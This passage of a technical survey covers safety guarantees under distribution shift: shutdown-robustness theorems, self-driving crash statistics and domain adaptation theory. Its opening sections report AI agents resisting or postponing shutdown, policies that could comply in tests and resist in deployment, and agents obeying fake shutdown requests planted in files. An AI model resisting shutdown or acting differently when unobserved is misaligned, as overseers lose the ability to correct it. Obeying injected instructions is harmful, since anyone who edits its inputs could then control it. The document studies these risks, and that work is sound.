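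The real sensitivity is probably far lower than $10^{264}$, since Newhouse and colleagues found that the values inside their model stayed well below the worst case. The theorem also needs $b$ only near the model's actual inputs. But gradients measured at tested inputs give only a lower bound on $b$, so the developer has the same problem as a SafeOpt user who needs a value for $L$.

### Agents that know where they are

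Gunter and colleagues remark that no safety guarantee is possible if the policy can always distinguish the test environment from the real one. A policy can assign any action to any state, so if every state shows which environment it belongs to, the policy can accept shutdown in all the test states and resist it in all the real ones.

In the language model theorem, this knowledge should increase the distance between the embeddings of test prompts and real ones. A more capable model will notice more differences between the two, so the distance will grow and the guarantee will weaken. Gunter and colleagues see some consolation in this, because a developer can detect the change by measuring the distance. But the developer needs real prompts to measure it, and a large distance shows only that the model separates the two groups, not that it would behave worse on one of them.

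The theorem for near-optimal agents is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers every near-optimal policy in the new environment. That includes policies that recognise the environment, since avoiding shutdown there would reduce their reward. But the theorem assumes that the agent is near-optimal for the reward the developer used in the calculation, and goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, violates that assumption. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the theorem could still be useful for an agent with a known but flawed objective, if that objective happens to favour shutdown.

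### Shutdown requests in different settings

Gunter and colleagues proposed experiments to test whether real models are robust to changes too large for the proofs to cover. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *ShutdownMod*, although they didn't measure distances between environments. They inserted shutdown requests into records of partly finished computer tasks and gave the records to seven models, 63,000 times in all. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature. The researchers counted postponing as a failure, which is stricter than Gunter and colleagues' definition.

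Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with shutdown requests in 0.9% of cases when fixing bugs in existing software and in 11.7% when completing tasks in a command-line terminal, though many people would call these settings similar. In the terminal tasks, its rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start to 2.9% for those near the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose over the bug-fixing tasks, from 1.6% to 6.1%.

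Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the models could not check who had sent the request. On the terminal tasks, Claude Fable 5 complied every time when it could check a signature, but failed to comply in 23% of cases when it could not. The tasks and the wording of the shutdown requests were the same, so a metric that compared only those would put the two conditions at distance zero.

Stopping isn't always the safe response. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files the models read while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A definition that treats every shutdown as safe would count those 26 as successes, even though anyone able to edit those files could have stopped the agent.

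## Reweighting test results to match new conditions, with self-driving cars as the example

Gunter and colleagues' theorems cover only very small changes to an environment. A much bigger change can be easier to handle if it affects only how often each situation occurs. Suppose a developer has tested a self-driving car mostly by day, with some night drives, and customers will use it at night half the time. The car has already driven in both conditions, so the developer can keep the old results and count the night drives more heavily.

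### Covariate shift and importance weights

A covariate is any recorded condition of a test, such as the light or the type of road. Write $x$ for the conditions of a drive, $p(x)$ for the share of test drives under those conditions, $q(x)$ for their share in use, and $f(x)$ for the chance of a failure. Under *covariate shift*, $p$ and $q$ differ but $f$ stays the same. The failure rate in use is then

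$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test drives in which each drive counts $q(x)/p(x)$ times, a ratio called its *importance weight*. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the method in 2000 as a way to train models. *Stratified Learning* (2021) explains that he proved a model fitted to weighted data approaches the best one for the new mix as the amount of data grows. The same weights work for estimating a failure rate.

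The method needs two assumptions. The first is that $f$ is the same in use as in the tests, so that a night drive with a customer is as risky as a night drive with a tester. The second is *overlap*, meaning that every kind of drive that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the tests.

The similarity metric here is crude. Two drives count as alike if their recorded conditions match, and otherwise a result from one provides no information about the other. SafeOpt's kernel, in contrast, assigns partial similarity to near matches.

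### A worked example

Suppose the developer has made 1,000 test drives.

| | Test drives | Failures | Share of tests | Share of use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Night | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The raw failure rate is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. With the weights, the three failures count as $1\times0.56+2\times5=10.56$ failures, so the estimate for the new mix is about 1.06%, three and a half times the raw rate.

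This estimate is less certain than 1,000 drives would suggest, because it depends heavily on only 100 of them. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times0.56^2+100\times5^2}\approx360,$$

where $w$ is the weight of each drive. Roughly speaking, the developer knows as much about the new mix as 360 random drives from it would have revealed. Even 360 is generous in this case, since most of the failures happened in the condition with the fewest drives. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, which is what about 210 drives from the new mix would give. Two failures in 100 night drives are compatible with a true night rate anywhere between 0.24% and 7%.

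One remedy is to flatten the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's version for training models, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights become 0.75 and 2.24, and the effective sample size rises to 800. But the estimated failure rate, after dividing by the sum of the weights, falls to 0.58%. Flattening moves the estimate back towards the test mix, so it understates the failure rate when the new conditions are harder than the old ones.

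Now suppose that 5% of customers' drives will be in fog and that the developer never tested in fog. The weight for fog is $0.05/0$, which is undefined. The developer might not notice, because there are no fog tests to weight and fog drops out of the sum. If the other 95% of drives fail at the estimated rate of 1.06%, the overall failure rate could be anything from 1% to 6%. A single test drive in fog would barely help, because its weight would be about 50 and the estimate would change by 5 percentage points depending on whether it failed.

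Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or that the analyst knows them exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes. But the developer has to forecast $q$ before release. If customers turn out to make 70% of their drives at night, the estimate rises from 1.06% to 1.43%.

### The cost of recording more conditions

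Recording more conditions makes the first assumption more believable. If the developer records light, rain, road type and traffic, a test drive and a customer's drive that match on all four are more likely to be equally risky. But ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 test drives cannot cover them all.

More testing can fill gaps caused by a small sample, but other gaps may remain. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, study comparisons between people who received a treatment and people who didn't. The more an analyst records about each person, the more accurately the record predicts which group the person belongs to. If it predicts the group perfectly, the groups don't overlap, however many people the study includes. D'Amour and colleagues also prove that good overlap limits how accurately any classifier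 can separate the groups.

Suppose a program is given the recorded conditions of equal numbers of test drives and customers' drives, and it correctly classifies 99% of the drives. Then some kinds of drive must be at least 50 times as common in customers' use as in testing, and the estimate will depend on a few heavily weighted results.

An analyst can make overlap look better by recording fewer conditions. Suppose all 100 night tests took place on dry roads, half of the customers' night drives will be on wet ones, and the car fails on 10% of wet night drives. The true failure rate in use is then about 3.1%. If the analyst records only light, the weights are still 0.56 and 5, the effective sample size is still 360, and the estimate is still 1.06%. If the analyst also recorded wetness, anyone could find the lack of overlap by counting the wet night tests. Without that record, the estimate relies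 on the false assumption that the failure rate at night is unchanged, and nobody can discover that it is false without driving on wet nights.

### RAND's mileage calculation

Early discussion of self-driving car safety focused on mileage. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans then suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher needs about $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})\approx275$ million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so about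 4 million miles without one would show, with the same confidence, that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to RAND's figure of 275 million. But RAND's death rate covers all American roads and all motor vehicles, including trucks and motorcycles, and 275 million miles on quiet streets in good weather could provide little evidence about safety in other conditions.

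### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page compares the company's crashes with a human benchmark. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

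| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Any injury: Waymo | Any injury: humans | Serious injury or death: Waymo | Serious injury or death: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 0.22 |

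The human figures depend on importance weighting, but in the opposite direction from the day-and-night example. Waymo leaves its own record as it is and reweights the human record to match the places where its cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the method. They all work at Waymo. The calculation goes like this:

1. Take police-reported crashes from the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways.
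2. Divide the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate the human crash rate in each cell.
3. Average those rates, counting each cell in proportion to Waymo's miles there.

If $m_s$ is Waymo's mileage in cell $s$ and $\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

$$\frac{\sum_s m_s\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}.$$

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a quiet cell and 6 in a busy one, and do 80% of their driving in the quiet cell. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo splits its miles equally between the two, the benchmark rises to 4. In the real data, which then covered 21.9 million Waymo miles, the adjustment raised the human rate in San Francisco by 10% to 47%, depending on how severe the crashes were. In Los Angeles County, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. At this level of detail, only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles were in cells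 with no human mileage data, and Chen and colleagues left those cells out.

Waymo also corrects human drivers' rate of crashes with any injury for underreporting. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the rate by about 47%.

Both corrections usually favour Waymo. Without the largest adjustment for place in San Francisco and the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate there falls from 6.71 to about 3.1. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 78% lower, so the corrections explain only part of its advantage.

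### Objections to the comparison

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that Waymo's mileage is very small compared with the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023, The Verge Today reports. Waymo's June 2026 total is still less than 0.01% of that. Waymo replies that once the human data are plentiful, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of Waymo miles and crashes, and that there are enough of both to establish a difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo is right about the statistics for the streets it drives on. The campaigners' comparison works better as an argument about coverage, since those trillions of miles include roads and weather that Waymo's sample lacks.

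Empty seats probably explain only a small part of the fall in injuries. A car with no driver, and sometimes no passenger, has fewer people inside to injure, but Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its airbags also inflate when the car is empty, and crashes that inflate airbags fell about as much as injuries did.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it represents average driving rather than a careful driver in a modern vehicle. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to build a benchmark for unimpaired drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that partly addresses the benchmark's limits by comparing Waymo with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers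 of recent cars with modern driver assistance, and 92% fewer than drivers overall. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for human drivers with the mix in the reports that all driverless operators must file, without using mileage. This can't show whether crashes are rarer overall, but if one type falls by more than the average, its share of the remaining crashes should shrink. The results are consistent with Waymo's finding of especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

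Time of day is a clearer gap. Waymo (2023) listed road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation as conditions to account for when comparing self-driving systems. The current human benchmark adjusts directly for road type and place, and adjusting for place probably accounts for some of the difference in density. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. When Chen and colleagues tested such an adjustment with 2016 data from San Francisco, it changed the human crash rate by between −2% and +16%, which is small compared with an 82% reduction.

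### A new city, a freeway and snow

Zero crashes in a small sample can look better than it is. The reported reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta is 100%, but the fleet has driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the rule of three, zero serious crashes over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, where the fleet has driven 67 million miles, the upper limit is about 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

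An analyst can't reweight by location for a city where Waymo has never driven, because every map cell there would have an infinite weight. The analyst has to describe streets by features that the old and new cities share, such as speed limits and traffic, and assume that those features capture everything that matters. This assumption has some support, since the injury rate for human drivers varies by a factor of 3.4 across the five areas, while Waymo's varies by only 1.7. It therefore seems reasonable to expect Waymo to have a low injury rate in another American city with similar streets and weather. But Waymo chose the five areas itself, and they are a small and unrepresentative sample. The human rate used for comparison also has to come from the new city.

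The data also combine many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. If a new version handles some situation worse, the first assumption fails even on familiar streets. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release using separate tests and a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. It doesn't use the crash comparison for this decision.

The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has too few freeway miles, so it gives no estimate for them. An analyst might try to reweight by type of crash instead. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, while all other injury crashes fell by about 89%. If rear-end crashes made up 60% of human injury crashes on some freeway, and both percentages carried over, the total reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. This assumes the car avoids each type of crash as well at 65 miles per hour as it does at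 30, which these data can't confirm.

The cities in the comparison get almost no snow. As with fog in the worked example, the 271 million miles therefore set no upper limit on the crash rate in snow.

### Operational design domains and the Tempe crash

Developers define a self-driving car's *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed for. The US Department of Transportation introduced the term in a 2016 policy and said that an ODD should specify the roads, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions. In a safety argument, an ODD often serves as a yes-or-no similarity metric, where all conditions inside it count as close enough to those tested.

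The weakness of this approach became clear in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had limited its tests in the area to mapped routes, roads other than highways, and speeds of up to 45 miles per hour. It excluded heavy rain and snow but set no limits on lighting. The crash happened within all these limits, on a dry, mapped road with street lights and at 45 miles per hour or less. The fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

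The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software could detect pedestrians but couldn't assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked the person continuously and classified them as a pedestrian throughout. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

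The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. After that second, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Jaywalking was foreseeable, since operators had occasionally seen people cross between intersections and Uber's training prepared them for it. But Uber's software and its list of test conditions didn't include it.

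The 50,000 earlier runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if all had ended safely, by the rule of three they would exclude only failure rates above about one in 17,000 runs. The runs also tested the car together with an operator who could take over. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator's attention therefore mattered, and an analyst who weighted the runs only by road, speed and weather would have missed it. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict jaywalking and keep an object's history when its classification changed.

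### Who chooses the conditions

In Tempe, Uber chose them. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state didn't require companies to apply for permission. It mainly required that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct the vehicle if necessary. In March 2018 the state began to require a written statement from companies testing without anyone in the car, but it had no process for checking these statements. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor.

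In the Waymo comparison, the choice is shared more widely. NHTSA decides which crashes companies must report, and those reports supply Waymo's crash counts. Waymo's researchers chose the map cells and road types. They also contributed to a checklist of good practice for such studies, which is being turned into an international standard. Government agencies influence the result less directly, through the human mileage they measure. If an agency doesn't record when people drive, neither Waymo nor its critics can weight the results by time of day.

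For each map cell, Waymo publishes the miles its cars drove, the miles humans drove and the number of human crashes, so an outside researcher can repeat the adjustment for location or try a different one. This is an advantage over Uber's test limits, which listed permitted conditions without failure rates.

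## Bounds and tests for data from a different distribution

Reweighting needs some overlap between old and new conditions, so it can't produce a crash rate for snow from drives without snow. But developers often have unlabelled data from the new conditions, such as camera images that nobody has yet checked for pedestrians. Learning theorists have studied what a developer can conclude from labelled data from one distribution and unlabelled data from another, a problem they call *domain adaptation*.

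Suppose the hospital robot has a sensor that scores how slippery the floor looks, and the robot slows down when the score is above some threshold. In the old wing, engineers recorded each spot's score and whether the wheels slipped there at full speed. In the new wing, they have only the scores. A rule of this kind makes an error when it keeps the robot at full speed where the wheels would slip, or slows it down where they wouldn't.

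### The bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every rule $h$ in a class $H$ of candidate rules satisfies

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h)\le\text{error}_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

For the robot, $H$ contains all possible thresholds. $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in $H$ achieves. $d$ is the *discrepancy* between the two distributions of inputs:

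$$\tfrac12 d=\max_{h,h'\in H}\bigl|\Pr_{\text{old}}[h\ne h']-\Pr_{\text{new}}[h\ne h']\bigr|.$$

Two thresholds disagree only on the scores between them, so the developer finds $\tfrac12 d$ by looking for the unbroken range of scores whose share differs most between the wings.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wing | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| New wing | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

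Scores 1 and 2 together make up 60% in both wings, and no unbroken range of scores differs by more than 10 percentage points, so $\tfrac12 d=0.1$. The combined share of scores 2 and 4 differs by 20 points (30% against 50%), but no pair of thresholds disagrees on exactly those two scores. The discrepancy leaves out this larger difference because it can't affect how often two candidate rules disagree.

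If the robot's rule has an error of 2% in the old wing and $\lambda$ is 3%, the error in the new wing is at most $2+10+3=15\%$. The proof compares $h$ with the rule $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$:

1. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the new wing, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree.
2. The share of new spots where they disagree is at most $\tfrac12 d$ above the share of old spots where they disagree.
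3. On an old spot they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their old errors.

Adding these up gives the old error of $h$, plus $\tfrac12 d$, plus both errors of $h^*$, which make up $\lambda$.

A developer can estimate the discrepancy without labels by training a classifier to tell the two wings apart. For the best classifier that picks out a range of scores, $\tfrac12 d$ is one minus the sum of its error rates on the two wings. In the table, a classifier that marks only score 4 as new is wrong on 10% of old spots and 80% of new ones, which again gives 0.1. Estimates from samples need a margin. With 10,000 scores from each wing and 95% confidence, the margin that Ben-David and colleagues prove adds 19 percentage points to the bound. Reducing it to one point requires nearly 6 million scores from each wing.

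This similarity metric depends on $H$, which the developer chooses. Adding rules to $H$ can only lower $\lambda$, because the larger set may contain a better rule, but it can only raise the discrepancy. If $H$ contains every possible rule, the discrepancy counts every difference between the distributions, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without further assumptions.

### Two worlds with the same data

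The developer still needs $\lambda$, which includes errors in the new wing. Unlabelled data can't supply it, as the following example shows.

Suppose a finer sensor gives scores from 0.00 to 9.99. Scores in the old wing all end in an odd digit, scores in the new wing all end in an even one, and within each wing all 500 scores are equally common. Any unbroken range contains almost the same share of each wing's scores, so $\tfrac12 d$ is 0.2%. None of the old wing's floors is slippery, so the rule "never slow down" makes no errors there.

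In world A, the new floors also grip, so the rule makes no errors there and $\lambda=0$. In world B, the cleaners have used a polish that the sensor can't detect, and every new floor slips, so the rule is wrong everywhere in the new wing and $\lambda=1$. The bound is then true but useless, since it limits the error to 100.2%.

However many scores the developer collects, the data are the same in both worlds, so any learning algorithm produces the same rule in both. On each new score, that rule is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

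Covariate shift holds in both worlds because it requires only that the same score has the same outcome in both wings, and no score occurs in both. The example with odd and even digits is artificial, but real data poses the same difficulty. Two camera images are hardly ever identical pixel for pixel, so a developer who assumes that identical images have identical labels learns almost nothing about new images.

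### The impossibility theorems

The example comes from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They use it to prove a theorem for any class $H$ whose VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way) is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. For every $\epsilon>0$, there are an old labelled distribution and a new unlabelled one with the following property. For every learning algorithm and all sample sizes, some way of labelling the new inputs satisfies three conditions:

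- The discrepancy $d$ is at most $\epsilon$.
- Covariate shift holds.
- With probability at least 1/2, the algorithm's error on the new data is at least 1/2.

They also prove that a small $\lambda$ is not enough without a small discrepancy. For this result, the first condition becomes $\lambda\le\epsilon$, and $H$ must contain rules that behave like thresholds on some set of inputs. A developer who has no new labels and makes no further assumptions therefore needs both $\lambda$ and the discrepancy to be small.

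Reweighting doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the old floors' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Floors below 8.5 grip, those from 8.5 to 9.5 slip, and those above 9.5 grip because they are rubber mats that only look slippery. The best threshold is 8.5, with an error of 5%. In the new wing, every score is above 9.5, so reweighting counts only the old mats. If the new floors are also rubber mats, reweighting cuts the error on them from 100% to 0. If they are wet tiles, it raises the error from 0 to 100%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, and $\lambda$ is no more than 10% in either.

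These examples have little or no overlap, so one might hope that good overlap would be enough. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that it isn't, unless the samples are enormous. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. For every finite set $X$ of possible inputs, there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which no algorithm can solve every problem that meets these conditions:

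- Covariate shift holds.
- Every input is at least half as common in the old distribution as in the new one, so no importance weight exceeds 2.
- Some rule in the class makes no errors on the new data.

An algorithm "solves" a problem if its error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\epsilon+\delta<1/2$. The theorem applies whenever the old and new samples together contain fewer than $\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$ inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, $|X|$, the number of possible images, is $2^{100}$. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, an algorithm would need about 870 trillion images.

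Which distribution the developer understands makes a great difference. If the class contains a perfect rule for the *old* data, the developer can learn a rule with very low error on that data, and the limit on the weights guarantees that the rule's error on the new data is at most twice as high. Smoothness also helps. Ben-David describes guarantees for an algorithm that copies the label of the nearest old input, provided that the boundaries between labels mostly run through regions with few inputs. The amount of data needed grows steeply with the number of dimensions, as it did for the agent with a mentor.

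### Declining to answer on some inputs

An algorithm can do better if it may decline to answer, much as an agent can ask for help. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a program that learned to find abnormal lung scans before 2019 and then encounters scans of COVID-19 patients. Their algorithm outputs a rule $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it will answer. The guarantee, called *PQ learning* after the old distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

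$$\Pr_{\text{old}}[x\notin S]+\Pr_{\text{new}}[x\in S\text{ and }h(x)\text{ is wrong}]\le\epsilon.$$

The formula limits errors on new inputs, but it limits refusals only on old ones. No useful limit on refusals could hold for every new distribution, because an algorithm should refuse every input if all of them are entirely unlike the old ones. An algorithm that refused everything would fail the test because it would also refuse the old inputs.

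Their main algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train a rule $h$ on the labelled old data.
2. Search the class for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on almost all the old inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones that the algorithm still plans to answer.
3. Refuse every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such $c$ remains.

Suppose the robot kept its grip on every old floor that scored below 3 and slipped on every one that scored above 5, and no old floor scored in between. The robot's rule uses a threshold of 4, but any threshold from 3 to 5 fits the data equally well. If 20% of the new floors score between 3 and 5, Rejectron finds the rules with thresholds near 3 and 5 and makes no prediction for floors in that range. It predicts the other 80% correctly.

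This works because Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the class contains a rule that is right on every input, old and new. That rule agrees with $h$ on almost all the old data. If $h$ made many errors on the new inputs it answered, the correct rule would be a suitable $c$, and the search would not have stopped. The assumption makes $\lambda$ zero and rules out the undetectable polish of world B.

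With $n$ inputs from each distribution and a VC dimension of $D$, the combined rate of refusals and errors is about $\sqrt{D/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about $D/n$ without a shift. For $D=100$ and a million inputs, that is 1% instead of 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better under a shift. If even the best rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate below the order of $\sqrt\eta$, so 1% of unavoidable error can become roughly 10%.

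A version of the guarantee holds even when an adversary who knows $h$ picks the new inputs. The adversary could find one mistake and repeat it thousands of times, but Rejectron can respond because it sees the unlabelled new inputs, including the repeats, before choosing $S$. A simple variant of the algorithm, which uses no labels to choose $S$, was tested on handwritten letters. It refused mostly the repeated mistakes in one test, and mostly capital letters in another where the classifier had been trained on lower-case ones. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when refusals would fall unfairly on some people. For example, a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people might refuse mostly dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues would prefer that developers collect better data in such cases.

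Step 2 is a hard search problem in general because *Rejectron* needs a subroutine that finds the best rule in a class for any set of labelled data, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) develops a practical statistical test from the algorithm. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives guarantees for PQ learning when the new inputs come from any distribution, even one chosen by an adversary.

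### Accepting or rejecting a whole sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for a task that a computer can do quickly. Their learner receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and either rejects the new sample as a whole or accepts it and outputs a rule. In the simplest version, some rule in the class is right on both distributions, and the learner must meet two conditions:

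- **Soundness:** with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts, its rule has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the new distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Soundness holds for every new distribution. Completeness is a weak requirement, since the learner may reject a harmless shift. In many dimensions, checking whether the two distributions are identical takes exponentially many samples, so the learner has to limit its check to the features that matter for the rule.

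Their main results concern *halfspaces*, rules that compare a weighted sum of an input's $d$ coordinates with a threshold (from here on, $d$ is the number of dimensions). Such a rule divides the input space with a flat boundary.

| Boundary | Distribution of old inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | May contain errors | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
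| Anywhere | Standard Gaussian | A halfspace fits perfectly | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Anywhere | Standard Gaussian | May contain errors | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |

An isotropic log-concave distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, has a single peak and the same spread in every direction. When no halfspace is perfect, the error guarantee becomes a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable.

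For example, suppose the inputs are two-dimensional and the old data determine the angle of a boundary through the origin to within 1 degree either way. The possible boundaries then give different classifications only in a double wedge that covers 4 of the 360 degrees. If the old inputs are equally common in all directions, about 1% of them fall in the wedge. If 30% of the new inputs fall there, the learner rejects. If almost none do, it accepts, since its rule can be wrong only inside the wedge.

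This fails when the boundary is so far from the origin that nearly all the old inputs have the same label, because the data then contain almost no information about the boundary's direction. The learner then checks whether the new inputs have roughly the right *moments*, which are averages of coordinates and of their products. If they do, few new inputs can lie beyond the boundary, and the learner gives every input the label that nearly all the old ones have.

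The combination saves a lot of time. With 100 dimensions and $\epsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the second row of the table gives about a billion steps and the third gives $10^{20{,}000}$. No fast method exists for some other classes. For example, any learner of this kind needs time exponential in $d$ to learn whether an input lies inside an unknown convex region.

### Testing one rule instead of every pair

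The original discrepancy compares all pairs of rules, including pairs that the old labels have already shown to be bad. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compare only the rule $\hat f$ that a developer wants to use with rules in a chosen neighbourhood $N(\hat f)$. Their *localized discrepancy* is

$$\max_{f\in N(\hat f)}\bigl(\Pr_{\text{new}}[\hat f\ne f]-\Pr_{\text{old}}[\hat f\ne f]\bigr).$$

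Suppose the old labels for the sensor with four scores leave only two plausible rules: slow down above 2, or slow down above 3. These rules disagree only on score 3, which makes up 30% of scores in the old wing and 20% in the new one. The localized discrepancy is therefore zero, although $\tfrac12 d$ was 10%.

Because the test checks less, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' learner for rules that combine several halfspaces can accept a wider range of harmless shifts, including some distributions with several peaks or many extreme values. Their method also separates training from testing, so a hospital could check a vendor's classifier on its own patients without the computing power needed to train it. The test runs in polynomial time, but training can be far slower, with a factor of $\exp(O(k^5/\epsilon))$ for $k$ halfspaces. Even for two halfspaces and $\epsilon=0.1$, this factor is about $10^{139}$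 with constants left out.

### Results from 2026

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that refusing single inputs is computationally equivalent to rejecting a whole sample, although the former seems harder, if the learner must work whatever the old distribution is. When a learner rejects a sample, it has found evidence that the old and new inputs differ. Klivans and colleagues use this evidence to divide the inputs into regions, then run the learner again within regions until it accepts or one distribution clearly dominates. The final algorithm refuses only inputs in regions that contain almost no old data.

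The equivalence also implies that a fast learner for halfspaces that worked for every old distribution would lead to a fast algorithm for learning DNF formulas (lists of alternative combinations of conditions). Finding such an algorithm is a long-standing open problem. The fast results for halfspaces therefore seem to depend on the old data having a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. However, Klivans and colleagues found that a learner can learn halfspaces quickly for any old and new distributions if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data.

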